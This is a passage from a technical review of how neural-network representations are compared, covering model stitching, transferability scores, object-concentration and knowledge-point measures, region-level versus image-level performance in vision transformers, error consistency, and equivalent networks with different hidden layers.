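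### Can networks that use different cues be stitched?

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) challenged the idea that successful stitching means two networks hold similar information in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They gave each digit its own background colour, then trained some networks to classify by colour and others by shape. They could stitch a colour network into a shape network at every layer they tried, and the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network on its own.

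Colour networks might still carry some information about shape, so the researchers removed the digits altogether. They also tried networks for unrelated tasks, and even replaced the early layers with random noise arranged in one cluster per class:

| Source of the feature | Network that receives it | Accuracy after stitching | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on plain colours | Classifier of grey digits | 100% | 99.0% |
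| Classifier of ten kinds of photograph | Classifier of birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered random noise | ImageNet classifier | 100% | 76.1% |

The colour result holds at every layer tested, the birdsong result only immediately before the final classifier, and the noise result from the fourth block onwards. Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit classifier to itself with all labels shifted by one, so that it labelled a 0 as a 1. This worked too, particularly in the later layers.

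The researchers' explanation is that stitching mostly detects whether a feature separates the classes into clusters. An affine mapping can send ten cluster centres to any ten points the receiving network requires, as long as the centres lie in sufficiently independent directions. It doesn't matter what distinguishes the clusters, whether colour, sound or nothing at all. In support of this, accuracy fell when the researchers added noise that blurred the clusters. Stitching did not always work, however. An ImageNet classifier trained on images without informative texture reached at most 49.2% accuracy when stitched into an ordinary one, which reached 76.1% on its own.

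These results are consistent with the fine-to-coarse theorem. When each digit has its own colour, colour and shape give the same information about the label, and about any coarser label such as "odd" or "even". Shuffling the colours makes the colour network fail on both tasks. The theorem covers only new labels for the same inputs, so a result can fail to carry over when the inputs change, even if the task stays the same.

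There was already evidence that stitches could succeed in the wrong places. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of small ResNets could feed much earlier layers of other networks with high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, asked whether stitching would at least rate a layer as most similar to itself. They compared the usual stitch, trained to get the labels right, with direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own feature. The table shows how often each score picked the correct layer:

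| Score | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, small transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on labels | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Balogh and Jelasity argue that training on labels makes the stitch create features that lead to the right answers but are unlike any the receiver normally produces. Direct matching avoids this by fitting the stitch to the receiver's real features.

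### The defenders' reply

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the critique by Smith and colleagues but want to repair stitching. They found that direct matching does not solve the problem of different cues, since it also gave high similarity in deep layers. They argue that the ordinary test fails because it measures only what happens after the stitch, not which differences between inputs each network disregards.

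In their version, the researchers first make a twin of each training image by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the first network's feature is almost the same as for the real image. They train the stitch on these twins, using the second network's responses to them as targets, and then test it on ordinary images. If the first network relies only on a coloured pixel, a twin may contain little else that is recognizable. If the second network detects animals, it will respond differently to the twin and to the real image, so a stitch trained on the twins won't work on real images.

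The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10 with one network that had learned from coloured pixels that gave away the class and another that had learned from ordinary images. Ordinary stitching showed high similarity in the deep layers, but with the new method similarity quickly fell to chance. It also fell further as the two networks' training differed more. The new method also greatly reduced the problem of stitches using clues that neither network had learned to use.

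This method handles the examples that motivated it well, but it is less simple than ordinary stitching. The targets must come from the second network, because a stitch trained on the correct labels still fails the test. Several versions of the method remain, and none was best on every architecture. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no independent measure of functional similarity to check the method against, and that they tested only image classifiers.

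### Tasks that are not coarser versions of each other

Recognizing a dog's breed and recognizing whether it is indoors are different tasks, and neither label determines the other. Two features can be equivalent for breed even if only one of them keeps the background, so the theorem doesn't establish how similar they are on the second task. Researchers can instead test the features on a combined label, such as "terrier, indoors". Both original tasks are coarser versions of the combined task, so equivalence on it implies equivalence on both. But this requires photographs with both labels, and it can't cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

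Classifiers and auto-encoders have similar CID curves, but similar amounts of information don't show that either network could use the other's features.

Without a guarantee, researchers can measure how general a layer is across several tasks. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, did this for a continuous family of tasks. Each network calculated the electric potential in a square with a concentrated charge at a certain position, and moving the charge gave a new task. The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers, using four random starts per position, and compared layers with SVCCA. If $\rho_0$ is the average similarity between networks trained on the same position and $\rho_\Delta$ the average at a distance $\Delta$, the specificity of a layer is

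$$\text{average over } \Delta \text{ of } \frac{|\rho_0-\rho_\Delta|}{\rho_0}.$$

A layer has a specificity of zero if it learns the same features wherever the charge is. The first layer was the most general, and in wide networks it settled at about nine dimensions, which corresponded to the two coordinates and to regions such as corners and walls. The fourth layer was specific to the charge's position in networks of most widths, and the third became more general as networks grew from narrow to medium width.

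Magill and colleagues checked this with transfer experiments, in which they froze the early layers of a network trained for one position and trained the remaining layers for another. They then divided the resulting loss by the loss from the same procedure with the position unchanged. The ratio was about 5 for the first two layers, which was within the range of error, and about 100,000 for the fourth. For the third layer it fell from 64 to 18 as the width grew from 8 to 16, while the SVCCA specificity fell from about 5% to 2%. The two methods agree on the ordering, but a difference of a few percent in similarity can go with a very large difference in loss. Once the networks were trained, the similarity calculations took 15 minutes, while the transfer experiments took hundreds of hours. This difference in time is a strong argument for using similarity to screen layers, though the transfer experiments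 covered only one pair of positions and four widths.

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) covers large vision transformers, which Almudévar and Ortega did not test. Mai, Zhang and colleagues stitched together DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP 2, trained on images and text. They first trained the stitch to reproduce the receiving model's final features, which requires no labels, and then trained it on the task. On satellite images, a stitch from layer 2 of DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 reached 51.7% accuracy this way but only 25.1% with task training alone. A stitch can therefore perform poorly because of how it was trained rather than because the features are incompatible.

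Mai and colleagues controlled for the effect of the stitching module by also inserting it into each single model. At layer 22, the two stitched combinations scored 71.8% and 72.2% on the satellite images, against 69.9% and 68.9% for the single models. The order of the models mattered here too. When CLIP, which was a weaker model in these tests, supplied the early layers, the stitched network could beat CLIP but not the stronger model that supplied the late layers. The stitched network did well when CLIP supplied the late layers.

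They also tested whether a stitch could carry over between tasks. They trained stitches on 1.1 million general images without using any task labels, then trained linear classifiers on the stitched features. The table compares these with stitches trained on images from the task itself:

| Direction | Satellite images, task-specific stitch | Satellite images, general stitch | Animal species, task-specific stitch | Animal species, general stitch |
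|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 | 54.7% | 53.8% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP 2 into DINOv2 | 50.8% | 50.0% | 75.5% | 77.7% |

Neither task is a coarser version of the other, so this is evidence of transfer in cases the theorem doesn't cover. But it comes from one pair of models at one late layer, and the two models could reach high accuracy using different cues.

### Predicting performance on a new task

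A score would be more useful if it could predict which network will do best on a new task before anyone trains a classifier. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested seven label-free scores on 260 vision models and six datasets. The datasets covered general objects, fine-grained categories, scenes and geospatial images.

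The most reliable was intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe the features. The estimate uses the distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ from each of $N$ features to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}\right)}.$$

If the features lie along a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is only about 7% further. But the reliability of every score, including this one, depended on the model's architecture and training. A score that ranks similar models well may therefore mislead when the candidates include both convolutional networks and transformers. Label-free scores for language models were similarly inconsistent between Pythia and BERT.

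A measure can also correlate with accuracy because of how accuracy is tested. Arputharaj and colleagues examined the condition number, which compares how much features vary along their widest and narrowest directions. It appeared to predict the accuracy of linear probes, but the correlation vanished when they classified images by their nearest neighbours instead. The condition number affects how well their method of fitting the probes works, so the correlation reflected a weakness of that method rather than the quality of the features.

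Other scores, called transferability estimates, use examples from the new task. Most also need labels for those examples, and they usually assume that all candidate models were trained on the same dataset, as *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) points out. These scores can help someone choose a model, but they aren't task-agnostic. Some are very simple, such as the nearest-neighbour classification that *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) proposes.

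The evidence that more complicated estimates work is weaker than their benchmark results suggest. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) found that common benchmarks use unrealistic sets of models whose ranking hardly changes from task to task. On these benchmarks, a simple rule that ignores the new dataset can beat the more complicated estimates. For example, if the same large model does best on birds, cars and aircraft, a rule that always picks that model looks accurate without predicting anything about transfer.

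*Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) describes a study by Agostinelli and colleagues that compared transferability estimates across 715,000 experimental variations. Even small changes to the candidate models, the target dataset or the way of scoring the estimates could change which estimate performed best. The choice of target dataset had one of the largest effects, so an estimate that succeeds on one task may not succeed on another.

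## Do whole-image results carry over to objects and regions?

Sorting photographs into dogs and cats takes one answer per image, but other tasks need answers about parts of the image. Segmentation labels every pixel, object detection draws a box around each object, and depth estimation gives the distance to each point. A score for the whole image can miss what these tasks need. Total CID, for example, is a sum over pixels, so it doesn't show how the values vary across the image.

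### The same total from different pixels

Let an image have four pixels, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ on a dog and $x_3$ and $x_4$ on the grass behind it. Layer A outputs $(4x_1, 4x_2, x_3, x_4)$ and layer B outputs $(x_1, x_2, 4x_3, 4x_4)$. As before, each pixel uses an equal share of the noise budget, so a pixel with four times the weight gets a quarter of the noise. With a budget of 64, chosen for round numbers, the layers compare as follows:

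| | Noise on each dog pixel | Noise on each grass pixel | CID of each dog pixel | CID of each grass pixel | Total CID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 1 | 4 | 2.05 bits | 4.05 bits | 12.2 bits |
| Layer B | 4 | 1 | 4.05 bits | 2.05 bits | 12.2 bits |

Layer A mostly discards the grass and layer B mostly discards the dog, but their totals are equal. Ma and colleagues introduced concentration to tell such cases apart. If $\Lambda$ is the set of pixels on the object and $n$ the number of all pixels, then

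$$\text{concentration} = \frac{1}{n-|\Lambda|}\sum_{i\notin\Lambda}H_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{i\in\Lambda}H_i.$$

Layer A has a concentration of 2 bits and layer B of −2 bits. (Unequal rescaling of the channels can change these values without changing the network's behaviour, as in the earlier two-pixel example.)

### Does concentration go with accuracy?

Ma and colleagues found that more accurate networks usually had higher concentration, but the comparison depends on the layer. On bird photographs, the VGG networks were less concentrated on the bird than AlexNet in the early layers and more concentrated in the late ones.

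They also give a theoretical argument. They define a layer's efficiency as the information its feature $F$ holds about the label $Y$, divided by the information it holds about the input $X$, and derive

$$\frac{I(F;Y)}{I(X;F)} = C_1 + \frac{C_2\cdot\text{concentration} - C_3}{2\,(C_4-\text{CID})}.$$

The four $C$ terms are constants and $C_2$ is positive, so at equal CID a higher concentration means higher efficiency. The derivation assumes that a fixed fraction of the information discarded from each region concerns the label. $C_2$ is the object's fraction minus the background's, and it is positive only because Ma and colleagues assume that the object matters more. The derivation also uses the difference between the two regions' total entropies, whereas the definition uses the difference between their averages. The two differences agree, up to a constant factor, only if the object fills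 half the image. The plotted correlation is therefore better evidence for the link between concentration and efficiency than the proof is.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that concentration doesn't suit tasks that depend on the background. A network that judges whether a dog is indoors needs features like layer B's. For segmentation and depth estimation, high concentration could even be a fault, because a layer that has discarded information about the sofa can't be used to outline it or estimate its distance.

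Their choice of images also limits the results. In most of their classification experiments, they cropped each image to the box around the object for both training and testing, so the CID curves describe pictures that were mostly bird. For the concentration curves, they enlarged the box to 1.5 times its width and height, so the original box fills 44% of the picture and the background is a margin around the bird.

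In an uncropped scene the bird might fill 5% of the picture. The network would have to find it first, and empty sky could dominate the background average. In a street scene with several objects, it would also be unclear which one belongs in $\Lambda$. The localisation test used uncropped photographs, but it only ranked pixels within one picture, so it doesn't show that the concentration curves would look the same on full scenes.

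### Counting knowledge points

Zhang and colleagues turned the same idea into a count. They divide an image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and compute one entropy $H_i$ for each cell. The baseline $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the background cells in the same network. A cell is a knowledge point if

$$\bar H - H_i > b,$$

where the threshold $b$ is 0.2 for most of their image networks. If the entropies are in nats, such a cell tolerates at least 18% less noise than a typical background cell. The quality of the points is the share that lies on the object, averaged over images:

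$$\lambda = \text{average of } \frac{N_{\text{object}}}{N_{\text{object}}+N_{\text{background}}}.$$

In the four-pixel example, layer A has two knowledge points, both on the dog, so $\lambda$ is 1. Layer B has none, because its dog pixels lie above the baseline and its grass pixels set the baseline. Layer B keeps the grass, but the count includes only what stands out from the background.

Zhang and colleagues used the count to study distillation. They trained student networks on bird photographs to reproduce a teacher's first fully connected layer and compared them with networks of the same design that learned from scratch:

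| Network | Teacher | Points on the bird | Points on the background | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | None | 25.50 | 11.50 | 0.70 |
| VGG-11 | VGG-11 | 34.06 | 8.89 | 0.80 |
| VGG-11 | VGG-16 | 37.11 | 11.50 | 0.78 |
| VGG-11 | VGG-19 | 41.44 | 8.67 | 0.83 |
| AlexNet | None | 24.00 | 5.90 | 0.80 |
| AlexNet | AlexNet | 35.29 | 4.07 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | VGG-16 | 39.14 | 4.45 | 0.90 |
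| AlexNet | VGG-19 | 38.36 | 4.14 | 0.90 |

Every student had more points on the bird than the network trained without a teacher. Some of this difference probably comes from the teacher's additional training data. In the main experiments, the teachers had first trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A VGG-16 student then had 43.77 points on the bird, compared with 22.50 for the network trained without a teacher. When the teacher had trained only on the bird photographs, the student had 29.57.

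Some results do not fit the pattern. With VGG-16 as the teacher, the VGG-11 student had as many background points as the network without a teacher, so $\lambda$ rose only because the student had more points on the bird. In an experiment on mammals, a student had more object points than its teacher (42.74 against 38.76). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's higher background baseline. But by their definition, a higher baseline lets more cells qualify, so the teacher must also have discarded more of the object. On photographs from the COCO dataset, students that imitated only a teacher's ten final outputs had fewer points on both object and background than networks trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues explain that these outputs contain little detail and mainly steer the student towards easy examples.

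The count also depends on its settings. For the VGG-16 student, it was 10.06 with an 8 by 8 grid and 82.70 with a 28 by 28 grid, and in both cases it was higher than for the network trained without a teacher. Lowering $b$ to 0.15 reversed the result for the background, with 14.37 points for the student and 13.37 for the other network. The finding that distillation adds object points is therefore fairly stable, but a count is hard to interpret without its grid and threshold.

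### Is the count still task-agnostic?

The method of Zhang and colleagues requires someone to mark the object, and what counts as the object depends on the task. In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the dog is the object for a network that recognizes breeds and the background for one that recognizes furniture. The dependence is even clearer with text. The researchers marked the words that express a sentiment as the foreground for film reviews, and the words related to the answer for question answering. They argue that having to mark the object does not hurt the method's generality, but by generality they mean a strong connection to existing mathematical theory, not independence from the task.

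The baseline makes networks even harder to compare, because a difference in their counts of knowledge points can come entirely from the background. Suppose a cell on the dog's ear has an entropy of 1.0 in two networks, but the average background cell has 1.3 in one and 1.1 in the other. With a threshold of 0.2, the ear cell is a knowledge point only in the first network, although both networks retain equal information about it.

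The method doesn't need a list of concepts such as "wing" or "beak", so it can detect regions that nobody thought to name. But it measures only how strongly each of the two networks favours one marked object over its surroundings, not how much each knows about the image as a whole.

### Better at images, worse at regions

Large vision models allow a more direct test, because researchers can measure image-level and region-level performance on the same network. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and computes a feature for each patch, plus one, the class token, that summarizes the whole image. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, trained without labels, mostly on images from Instagram.

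They tracked both whole-image and region-level performance during training. A linear probe on the class token classified ImageNet photographs, and another on the patch features segmented images from Pascal VOC, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The usual segmentation score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages the result over classes. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level.

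Changes in the patch features explain the decline. At 200,000 steps, a patch on an object resembled mainly the patches around it. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled many unrelated patches elsewhere in the image. Patch features had also become more like the class token, so they carried less information about their own location.

The repair, Gram anchoring, compares the current model with an earlier copy of itself. Let $X_S$ be the table of patch features for one image in the current model and $X_G$ the table in the copy, with each feature scaled to length 1. The additional loss is

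$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \|X_SX_S^T - X_GX_G^T\|^2.$$

These are tables of inner products like those in CKA, but between patches of one image instead of between images. The features can rotate freely as long as the similarities between patches stay the same. Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million steps, and it still improved the region-level results within 10,000 steps:

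| Version | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation, ADE20k (mIoU) | Depth error, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Gram anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Anchored to the copy from step 200,000 | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Same, with the copy given larger images | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

ADE20k contains scenes with 150 categories, and NYUv2 contains indoor scenes. The repair slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy, so it would have looked harmful by that measure alone. The copy used as an anchor has to come from before the decline, since one from step 1,000,000 gave worse results. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, uses the same method, with an anchor from before its patch features began to degrade.

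In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same decline as in DINOv3 across sixteen methods of training without labels. Segmentation performance fell by 4.0% from its best level even when they trained and tested a model on the same dataset, so a mismatch between datasets can't fully explain the decline.

Existing label-free scores would not have warned them. In their experiments, scores designed for whole images correlated negatively with performance on regions. They therefore built a score from patch features:

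$$\text{DSE} = M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{intra}} + w\,M_{\text{dim}}.$$

An algorithm first groups the patches into clusters. $M_{\text{inter}}$ measures how far patches lie from the nearest other cluster, $M_{\text{intra}}$ measures how wide the clusters are, and $M_{\text{dim}}$ is the effective rank of the patch features. Choosing saved versions of a model by this score improved segmentation by 3.0% on average. However, the weight $w$ depends on how much the terms vary across the versions being compared, so scores for two different networks are not on a common scale. The score is suited to choosing among versions from one training run.

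### A different best layer for each task

Region-level information can also be present in a network but missing from its last layer. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained a 50-layer vision transformer called PEcore to match images with their captions. They then froze it and tested its layers on several tasks:

| Task | Best layer | Score at the best layer | Score at the last layer |
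|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects in video, DAVIS (higher is better) | 32 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | 39 | 0.249 | 0.309 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k (higher is better) | 44 | 41.5 | 38.6 |

The best layer for answering questions about images was 47. Tracking peaks early because, from layer 33 on, a few background patches turn into what Bolya and colleagues call global tokens, which collect information about the whole image and which all other patches draw on. The tracking test cannot use this information because it has no trained decoder and only matches similar patches between frames. The other tasks can use it, and they peak later.

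Bolya and colleagues then moved these features to the last layer by training the model further. They trained that layer to reproduce the features of the original layer 41, and to make the similarities between patches match those in the output of SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects. The resulting model, PEspatial, scored 61.5 on tracking and 48.9 on segmentation at its last layer. Its depth error there was 0.275, lower than at PEcore's last layer but higher than at PEcore's layer 39.

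The choice of layer and decoder can reverse which of two models does better. Siméoni and colleagues estimated depth with a linear probe on the last layer and found an error of 0.590 for PEcore and 0.372 for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Bolya and colleagues used a larger decoder on each model's best layer and found an error of 0.249 for PEcore and 0.279 for DINOv2. These results can both be right, because the tests used different layers and decoders.

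### What image-level accuracy predicts

Siméoni and colleagues tested seven models on both image-level and region-level tasks, each with linear probes on the frozen network:

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation, ADE20k (mIoU) | Depth error, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | Images and text | 89.3% | 38.9 | 0.590 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1% | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4% | 55.9 | 0.309 |
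| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Imitation of several models | 88.0% | 53.0 | 0.340 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3% | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| Web-DINO | Images | 85.9% | 42.7 | 0.466 |
| Franca | Images | 84.8% | 46.3 | 0.445 |

The correlation calculated from these rows is −0.04 between ImageNet accuracy and segmentation, and −0.98 between segmentation and depth error, so a model that segments well also tends to estimate depth well. There are only seven models, and their ImageNet scores lie within five points of each other. Image-level accuracy would surely predict segmentation and depth better over a wider range that included weak or untrained networks, but it did not predict either among strong models, which are the ones people choose between.

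The close link between segmentation and depth does not extend to every region-level task. Siméoni and colleagues located objects in Pascal VOC photographs by grouping similar patches, without a trained decoder. With DINOv2, this method found the object in 55.6% of images from the 2007 collection, compared with 61.1% for a much smaller model from the original DINO family and 14.2% for PEcore, which had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table.

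Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, examined why results differ among region-level tasks. They trained vision transformers of four sizes on ImageNet, with and without iBOT, a loss that hides some patches and trains the network to predict their features. Adding iBOT improved classification at every size, and the improvement carried over to segmentation and detection. But iBOT often hurt tasks that depend on fine detail, such as recognizing altered copies of a picture. It made video tracking worse in the two smaller models and slightly better in the two larger ones.

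They then measured, without labels, how well a linear decoder could recover a patch's colours and textures from its features, and how reliably patches from a cropped view matched the right part of the full image. In the smaller models, iBOT weakened the matching but left colour and texture mostly recoverable. In the larger models, the matching held up or improved, while colours and textures became harder to recover from the last layer. This fits the tracking results, since tracking relies on matching. It also explains how segmentation can improve while detail disappears, because labelling a patch "building" doesn't require the network to tell the windows from the wall.

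Gram anchoring did not restore both properties either. When Weng and colleagues anchored models to a version trained without iBOT, the middle-sized ViT-B improved mainly at matching. The larger ViT-L recovered some colour and texture information in its late layers but did not consistently improve at matching.

Detection results are harder to predict from frozen features because the best systems train large detectors on top of them. Siméoni and colleagues added a detector with 100 million trainable parameters to the frozen DINOv3 and scored 65.6 out of 100 on COCO. A system that retrained all of PEspatial scored 65.3. The gap was much larger with linear probes on ADE20k, where DINOv3 scored 55.9 and PEspatial scored 49.3.

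A region-level score can mislead too if it covers only the object. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) compared 64 vision networks on outlining trees and estimating depth. With 25 of them, the system labelled almost everything "tree". Their overlap score was still about 0.93 for trees but close to zero for the background, so the average was about 0.46. The best network for outlining trees was not the best for estimating depth.

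How well an image-level score predicts region-level performance depends on what differs between the networks. When Weng and colleagues added a patch-level loss and changed nothing else, the image-level score rose along with segmentation and detection. During long training runs, the image-level score and segmentation moved in opposite directions. Among strong models with different training methods, the image-level score was unrelated to segmentation and depth. For a new model, a linear probe on patch features from several layers predicts segmentation and depth better than ImageNet accuracy does, but tasks such as tracking need to be tested separately.

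## What does accuracy leave out?

Suppose that two models each classify 900 of the same 1,000 images correctly. They may be wrong on the same 100 images or share no errors at all, but their accuracy is 90% either way. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a score called error consistency that tells these cases apart. It uses Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

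Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. In the example, $p_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If the models share all 100 errors, kappa is 1. If they share none, they are both right on 800 images and never both wrong, so kappa is $(0.80-0.82)/0.18$, or about −0.11.

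*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for two models of equal accuracy, kappa is the share of answers one model copies from the other if it produces the rest independently. A kappa of 0.5 in the example means 55 shared errors, 50 of them copied and five due to chance. The highest possible kappa falls when accuracies differ. A model that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time cannot exceed 0.29, even if the weaker model makes every error that the stronger one makes. Kappa is also noisy, with a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. Klein and colleagues reanalysed two benchmarks that compare vision models with people. They confirmed the general gap between people and models, but many differences between models were not statistically significant.

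In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) found that accuracy is a poor predictor of where a model errs. They showed 80 silhouettes of objects to 45 vision models and compared the answers with those of ten people. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four matched the error consistency between people. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level, and some of their shortfall may arise because kappa, the measure of error consistency, has a lower maximum when accuracies differ. In 37% of all pairs of models, the more accurate one had the less human pattern of errors, compared with the 50% we would expect if accuracy and human-like errors were unrelated.

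Kappa ignores which wrong answer a model gives, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one collection of results, every pair of models exceeded the 12.7% agreement expected from random choice, and two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more, possibly because questions with a faulty answer key make up a larger share of their errors. Correcting such a score for chance requires enough shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a pair of models had on average only 76 usable AGIEval benchmark questions that both got wrong.

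Two networks with equal accuracy can behave differently, and even two that give the same answer to every input can have different hidden layers.

### The same function from different hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much the hidden layer of a two-layer network with no activation function can vary without changing the output. An invertible linear map can transform the hidden features, as in any layer without an activation function. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels them.

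Braun and colleagues studied a network whose task was to place items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved the task as well as possible while the items' hidden features, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. The distances between the features were unrelated to the hierarchy.

They next asked which demands on a network would rule out such arbitrary features. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. The smallest possible network shows why. Let it have one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ whose product is 1. If we add independent noise of variance $s^2$ to both weights, the expected squared error for the input 1 is

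$$s^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)+s^4.$$

With weight noise of $s=0.1$, the error is 0.020 for the weights 1 and 1, but 0.161 for the weights 4 and 1/4. Without weight noise, both networks copy their input, so no test on inputs can distinguish them. In larger networks, minimizing the error under weight noise fixes all distances between hidden features, although the features can still rotate.

Braun and colleagues also simulated comparisons between such networks. How well one network's features predicted another's depended mainly on how constrained each network's features were, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. RSA was reliable only when both networks were of a type whose distances are fixed.

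They then trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, and rewrote them without changing their outputs by rescaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding neurons that the output layer ignores. These changes to the hidden features did not affect the error on new digits, but when the researchers added noise to the weights, the rewritten networks got worse faster than the originals. The study did not test further training or transfer to another task. Its rewritten networks are also extreme cases, since training from small initial weights tends to produce more orderly networks.

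### One algorithm for addition, or two?

Researchers have also looked for differences that arise during training rather than from deliberate rewriting. The best-known case involves addition on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. One design learned its attention weights, while the other kept them uniform. Both reached perfect accuracy, but the researchers concluded that they used different algorithms.

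Both networks place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. The network with learned attention appeared to add the two angles, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. The network with even attention appeared to average the two points and work out the answer from their midpoint, which it calls the Pizza algorithm. The scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

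$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The Clock and Pizza scores are both highest when $c$ is the right sum, but the additional factor weakens the Pizza score when $a$ and $b$ lie nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $w$. Within single circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the even-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

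Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They grouped all the neurons that use the same $w$ and examined how each group arranges the pairs of numbers. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both the published Clock network and the Pizza network, and both formed the filled disc expected of a Pizza. They argue that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, also describes both networks as following one procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

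The two designs' neurons still differed slightly but significantly across hundreds of trained networks. In the two published networks, the correct answer's score depended much more on $a-b$ with even attention than with learned attention. Whether these differences amount to two algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes, so modular addition is weaker evidence for different internals than it seemed in 2023. The differences also have no known consequences. The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared correctly answered every pair of numbers held back from training, and neither Zhong and colleagues nor Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report whether one design would learn a related task faster.

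### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Plotting a hidden neuron's output at every pixel also produces an image, which shows everything the neuron does.

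One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing favourites from a set of 15, with no fixed goal. After many generations, one line of images became a skull. Kumar and colleagues then gave the same arrangement of layers random weights and trained it conventionally to reproduce the skull. The two images look identical, but the networks' hidden layers are very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns that becomes symmetric only at the output.

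The researchers call the second kind of feature fractured and entangled. It's fractured because the two halves of the skull come from separate calculations where one would do, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. To show the consequences, they varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture meaninglessly. They picked the most favourable examples for both networks but published all the others, and changing random combinations of weights gave similar results.

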